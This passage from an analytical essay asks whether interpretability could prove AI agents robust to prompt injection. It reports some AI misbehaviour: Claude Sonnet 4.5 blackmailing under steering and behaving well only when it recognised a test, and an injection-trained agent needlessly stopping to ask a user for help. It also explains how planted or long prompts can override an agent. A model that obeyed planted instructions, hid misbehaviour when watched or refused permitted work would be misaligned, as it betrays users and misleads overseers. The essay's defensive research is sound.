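The choice of model could also explain the failed search. Qwen2.5-7B broke an explicit instruction in almost a third of its actions, and a weak model may do so for many unrelated reasons. One action might fail because the model lost track of a long list, and another because it copied a label from its history. Each error could have a local cause, but averaging over all the errors would make the cause look diffuse. Aghzal and colleagues report that leading models also invent page elements, but the mechanism may differ, since the work on rhymes showed that models of different sizes can produce similar text in different ways.

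A weak method is the best supported of the three explanations here. The search took place after the point where steering worked best, it relied on crude changes of scale, and one direction could still reverse most of the errors. This evidence doesn't show that the cause is local, because many components could write to that direction.

A more informative search would start from the direction itself. Gong, Han and colleagues measured how much each component wrote along their tool-call vector. Researchers could do the same at the start of the selector, then remove the main contributors together with their backups. They should also check that the search can succeed. They could train a copy of the model to invent page elements by changing only a few chosen heads, then see whether the method finds those heads in full website tasks. If the method found the planted cause but no compact cause in the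 original model, and the result held for a stronger agent, a distributed cause would become the more likely explanation.

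## Could looking inside show that agents cannot be made robust?

Suppose a search like this succeeded, and researchers found that a few attention heads make an agent follow planted instructions. They would know why that one model goes wrong, but not yet whether its next version will too, or whether any agent could avoid the problem and still be useful.

### Four claims, from one failure to every agent

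Let X be the set of contexts an agent could encounter, including those an attacker can produce. F(M, x) means that in context x, model M abandons its intended task with a probability its developer would not accept. D is the set of models that developers could train with a given design, and U is the set of agents useful enough to deploy, whatever their design. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every".

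| Claim | In symbols | Extra premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This model fails for this reason | F(M, x₀), and mechanism m causes it | None beyond the experiment |
| This model must fail on some input | ∃x ∈ X: F(M, x) | Some context in X triggers m |
| Every model of this design must fail | ∀M ∈ D, ∃x ∈ X: F(M, x) | Every way of training the design leaves m, or another mechanism that fails |
| Every useful agent must fail | ∀M ∈ U, ∃x ∈ X: F(M, x) | Being useful requires such a mechanism |

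If x₀ was a real attack, it belongs to X, so this model must fail on some input, and no one needs to look inside the model to establish that. The extra premise matters when researchers produced the failure by steering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed more often when researchers added the "desperate" vector, but someone would still have to find text that pushes the activations equally far.

Showing that a whole design cannot be made robust takes much more evidence than showing it for one model, because the claim also covers models that nobody has trained. Mechanisms differ even between existing models. Steering the role representation affected attacks on GPT-OSS-20B but not on Qwen3-30B.

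The order of the symbols also matters. "∀M, ∃x" allows a different failing context for each model, so retraining a model may force attackers to start their search again. The claim that a single context makes every model fail would be written "∃x, ∀M" and is much stronger.

One robust model would refute the claim that models of its design cannot be made robust. But showing that a model is robust requires ruling out failure in every context in X, and no finite set of tests can do that when X is practically endless.

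### A role score that retraining can fix

An invented agent makes the gap between one model and a whole design concrete. It decides whether to follow an instruction by computing a role score:

score = a·label + b·style

The label is +1 for text from the user and −1 for text from a tool. Style measures how much the text sounds like a user, and an attacker can raise it up to a limit S. The agent follows any instruction with a score above zero. The highest score a planted instruction can reach is −a + bS, so the agent is vulnerable when bS exceeds a.

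| Agent | a | b | S | Highest attack score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | Obeys the attack |
| Retrained to rely more on the label | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | Ignores it |
| Retrained to rely less on style | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.4 | Ignores it |
| Retrained to rely more on the label, with a more skilled attacker | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | Obeys the attack |

A researcher who measured a and b in the original agent would fully understand its failure and could predict that every attack with a style above 2 will work. This would be the strongest grade of evidence about one model, but it would not support the claim about the design, because two different kinds of retraining fix the fault.

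The mechanism would limit how robust agents can be only if something kept a below bS however the agent was trained. Role confusion in current models doesn't show this, because developers can change the training data that encourages it. A transformer also rescales the activations before each layer uses them, which limits how far any text can push a linear score, so an attacker can't defeat every agent with a positive b by increasing S indefinitely. Two other possibilities are more serious. A long enough attack might overcome any finite resistance, or an agent might need a small a to do its job.

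### Long prompts as accumulating evidence

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result of the first kind. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component P₊ and a badly behaved one P₋, with a small weight α on the bad one. Each sentence of a prompt acts as evidence about which component is writing. By Bayes' rule, after sentences s₁ to sₙ the odds in favour of the bad component are

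odds = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s₁ … sₙ) / P₊(s₁ … sₙ)

Suppose α is one in a million, and an attacker can write sentences that are each twice as likely under the bad component. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, and after 27 the bad component has a probability of 99%. Training that reduces α without bringing it to zero only lengthens the prompt the attacker needs, as does adding a protective system prompt.

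The proof assumes that the bad component keeps some weight and behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that the attacker can always write sentences that favour it. The context must also be long enough. If each sentence favours the bad component by a factor of only 1.01, the attacker needs about 1,390 sentences to reach even odds. With a factor of 1.0001, the attacker needs about 138,000, or nearly 2.8 million tokens at 20 tokens a sentence.

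When an agent reads a web page, the attacker controls only the text under the tool label. If training made the model treat such text as no evidence about how it should behave, the factor would be 1 and no length of planted text would be enough. In the invented score, this corresponds to b = 0. Wolf and colleagues' result is therefore conditional, and whether its conditions hold for a given agent is an empirical question. Interpretability could help answer it by measuring how far a representation such as the user score moves as the planted text gets longer, and whether it levels off.

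### No built-in boundary

Engineers more often give a simpler argument for a limit on robustness. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to a basic weakness of current models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text in their context.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar argument in December 2025 by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form. Programmers can stop that attack by sending their own command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, and the centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the same way. OpenAI wrote that month that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

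These forecasts come from organisations that deal with the attacks, so they are worth taking seriously as advice about deployment. Their argument supports the view that nothing in the design guarantees safety. It doesn't show that every model with this design must fail, because a model could learn a boundary between sources that nobody built into it. Two transformer layers are enough to track roles from special tokens alone, so some settings of the weights do keep the sources apart. A claim about the whole design must therefore be about which weights training finds, and a mechanism in one trained model is a single data point about that.

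### Instructions an agent should follow

The other possible reason for a small a is that agents need to act on some of what they read. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to change a password. The website requires a verification code, which the agent can retrieve with its tools. An undefended model completed the task. A model trained to resist injections stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to work without further help. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that such training keeps pushing a model away from following directions in tool results and gives it much less reason to follow legitimate ones.

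The invented agent has the same conflict. Suppose a helpful note in a tool result has a style of 2. The agent follows the note only if 2b exceeds a. But then 3b also exceeds a, so any choice of a and b that makes the agent follow the note also lets an attacker who can reach a style of 3 succeed.

The conflict disappears if the agent can use one more piece of information, such as how well an instruction fits the user's request:

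score = a·label + b·style + c·fit

Let fit run from 0 to 1, with a = 2, b = 0.5 and c = 3. The helpful note, with a style of 2 and a fit of 1, scores 2, and the agent follows it. An unrelated attack with a style of 3 and a fit of 0 scores −0.5 and fails. If the attacker raises the fit to 0.2, the score rises to 0.1 and the attack succeeds. The limit therefore applies to agents that use only two kinds of information. When an agent also uses fit, an attack's success depends on how well the attacker can imitate a relevant instruction.

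Sometimes an attacker can imitate a legitimate message perfectly. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier, and an email from the supplier's address gives new bank details. An honest supplier and a thief who has taken over the supplier's mailbox could send exactly the same email. An agent that decides from its context alone will treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong in at least one of them. This is the best argument for the claim that every useful agent must fail. It doesn't depend on neural networks, because a human assistant with the same information would have the same problem.

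The agent can avoid this limit by asking the user or checking through another channel, so the limit applies only if "useful" includes acting alone in such cases. The harness can also restrict what the model's choices can do. Dhouib and colleagues describe CaMeL, a system that fixes the sequence of steps from the user's request and enforces rules outside the model. A planted instruction can't add a step even if the model treats it as genuine. The model in such a system may fail without the agent failing, so results about a model's internals don't carry over directly to agents. However, a task whose next step appears only in a tool result, as in the password example, fits badly into a sequence fixed in advance.

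### Marking data inside the model

Other defences try to give the model the boundary it lacks between trusted and untrusted text. Spotlighting is a simple one that marks untrusted text within the prompt. In tests by Dhouib and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.8-27B from 5.8% to 0.9%, but on Gemma-4-12B the rate rose from 39.5% to 43.9%. The marks are themselves only text, so each model has to have learned to follow them.

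*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the mark that distinguishes data from instructions into the model. A transformer normally starts from the same vector for a word wherever the word comes from. ASIDE rotates that vector by 90 degrees if the word belongs to data. In two dimensions, a word that starts as (3, 1) in an instruction would start as (−1, 3) in a web page. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, and an attacker can't undo it by choosing different words, because the software applies it according to the source. After ordinary fine-tuning, models with this rotation separated instructions from data better than standard ones and resisted more injections, even without training on attacks, though some attacks still succeeded.

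A small change to the design reduced the confusion, which is evidence against the claim that every transformer must confuse the two. In terms of the invented score, though, the rotation makes the label easier to read without fixing the value of a, so later layers still have to learn to use the label. Over a long trajectory, an agent may also copy a planted instruction into its own reasoning or into a summary. The copy may no longer carry the rotation, and the agent may treat it as its own conclusion.

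### Training a model to act as if the attack were absent

RAISED leaves the design alone and changes the training. Dhouib and colleagues wanted a model that behaves, in the presence of an injection, as the original model behaves without it. They first had the original model invent small tool-using tasks, solve them, and write injections for the tool results. Many of the tasks could be solved only by following legitimate guidance in a tool result. They then trained a copy of the model to reduce

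loss = Σᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ p(· | hᵢ′))

Here qᵢ is the original model's probabilities for token i in the clean context, and p is the copy's probabilities in context hᵢ′, which is either the clean context or the same context with injections added. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The target is the same with or without injections, so the copy learns to ignore them and keep using the rest of the tool result.

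They tested the method on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks in which outside material may also contain instructions the agent should follow.

| Model and benchmark | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean tasks completed before | Clean tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDojo | 39.5% | 1.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDyn | 53.4% | 1.6% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
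| Nemotron-3-Nano, AgentDojo | 11.7% | 0.5% | 48.5% | 50.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, AgentDyn | 17.6% | 1.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDojo | 5.8% | 0.9% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDyn | 4.2% | 0.1% | 66.7% | 68.3% |

The results suggest that an agent can resist injections without losing much usefulness, depending on the method used to defend it. An earlier method, SecAlign++, trains a model to prefer answers to the user's task over answers to the injection. It cut the attack success rate on Gemma in AgentDyn to 1.0%, but the model then completed only 45.6% of clean tasks, about a quarter fewer than without the defence. RAISED reduced attacks almost as much, and clean-task completion fell by less than two percentage points.

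Dhouib and colleagues also tested the effects of the training target and the tasks separately. Standard fine-tuning on a general collection of tool-use conversations reduced Gemma's clean score on AgentDyn to 17.5%. Training it to match the original model's probabilities on the same conversations gave 55.5%, and using the model's own tasks as well gave 60.0%. The score was 56.7% when they no longer steered those tasks towards legitimate guidance. Much of the apparent conflict between safety and usefulness therefore came from the training method.

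They also compared Gemma's activations on 88 pairs of AgentDojo contexts with and without an injection. The injection's effect peaked at layer 31 of 48, where it changed the original model's activations by 45% of their length, compared with 29% after SecAlign++ and 23% after RAISED. On 72 of the pairs, they also checked whether the model began the tool call that the attacker wanted. The original model did so in 62.5% of cases, the SecAlign++ model in 13.9% and the RAISED model in 12.5%. The two defended models differed by only one case, although the injection changed the SecAlign++ model's activations noticeably more, so the size of the change is only a rough guide to whether a model will follow the injection. The planted text still affected both defended models' activations, which may be useful because a user might ask what a suspicious email says.

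All the attack rates come from static attacks, whose wording doesn't depend on the defended model. An adaptive attacker tries an attack, sees what happens and improves it. Dhouib and colleagues tried to build one with a program that learns to write better injections, but for most combinations of model and defence none of its attempts succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't count this as robustness and leave the question open. There is reason for caution, because persistent human attackers broke earlier defended models from 2025 that had near-perfect benchmark scores.

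Even a success rate of 1% is far from "no context in X". If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, an attacker making 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacks that still succeed prove that most of these trained models fail on some input. However, RAISED casts doubt on the more ambitious claim that an agent can't become much more robust without becoming much less useful.

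### Proofs that cover every input

Researchers apply probes, steering and patching to a sample of contexts, so these methods can reveal a counterexample to robustness but can't rule out failures in other contexts. A proof could rule them out, and interpretability may make such proofs shorter.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. Lists of four numbers between 0 and 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can prove the network's accuracy by checking them all. If a researcher knows how the network finds the largest number, the computer can instead check a few properties of the weights and derive a minimum accuracy for the whole set. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs needed more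 understanding of the mechanism, and among proofs of similar length, more accurate explanations gave higher guaranteed accuracy.

The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation did not cover. A proof has to assume the worst case for these weights, and the effect of these assumptions adds up across the network. For example, the invented agent is safe after retraining, because with a = 2, b = 0.5 and S = 3 the highest attack score is −0.5. But if the researcher can establish only that a is at least 1.7 and b is at most 0.6, the best provable limit on the attack score is −1.7 + 1.8 = 0.1. The proof fails although the agent is robust, so a failed proof is not evidence that an agent is vulnerable.

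Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later applied the approach to one-layer networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they had trained, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as checking every input. Explanations from earlier work gave no useful guarantee. This is progress in testing explanations, but the networks are still tiny. By comparison, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens.

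A guarantee of average accuracy would also be the wrong kind for security. An accuracy of 99.9% on 16.8 million inputs leaves about 17,000 errors, and an attacker can choose any of them. A more promising target is a narrow property, for example that no text under the tool label can raise one particular score above a threshold. Proving this would correspond to proving that a exceeds bS, and would not require explaining the rest of the model. A security guarantee would still need a limit on everything else that affects the action, since a model that keeps the roles apart perfectly may obey an instruction for some other reason.

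Each compact proof also covers only one set of weights. To prove that every model with a given design must fail, researchers would need a theorem about all the weights that training could produce. If interpretability research kept finding the same fault in models trained very differently, that might suggest such a theorem, but experiments on trained models couldn't prove it.

### Why two laboratories changed their aims

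Complete reverse engineering appealed partly because it might provide such guarantees, but two of the leading groups have moved away from it. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team was turning to problems where it could measure progress on a concrete task. They wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach, though they couldn't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment.

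The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains part of the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and its autoencoders got better at reconstructing activations, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before they could rely on the features. The team had expected probes built on these features to generalize better to new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't.

Anthropic's standard alignment tests had found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. The experiment showed that the apparently perfect score was misleading, and it did so without anything close to a full understanding of the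 model. If the model had still behaved well under steering, the experiment could not have confirmed the score, because the model might fail in some other way.

Nanda, who heads the DeepMind team, has been more pessimistic about guarantees. In remarks quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he saw no realistic path to understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

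Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, and that it now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months. One reason for the change is urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read the text may miss more. Agents have also attacked real systems, and investigators need to know what a model was representing when it acted.

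The change of aims is evidence of what experienced researchers expect from complete reverse engineering and what they need sooner. It isn't evidence that agents can't be made robust, since a model can be robust even if no one can prove it. Not everyone accepts the new priorities. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers judge work by how much it improves a metric, work that only produces understanding gets abandoned. The search for guarantees would be among the first to go, since a partial proof doesn't improve any benchmark. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should keep following their curiosity, but think too many already do.

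The strongest challenge to their pessimism comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the neuron directions had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. The more ambitious approach still attracts interest. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership.

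If Cammarata is right, researchers could study circuits directly in the original network, and explanations of single failures should become easier to find, but guarantees of robustness would remain difficult. In a network with a million neurons, 3% unexplained would leave 30,000 neurons, and knowing what each neuron does isn't enough to know what they do together. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes another Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Because that figure is an average over ordinary text, a proof of robustness would have to cover the removed activations as well. An attacker could search for a web page on which they change what the agent does.
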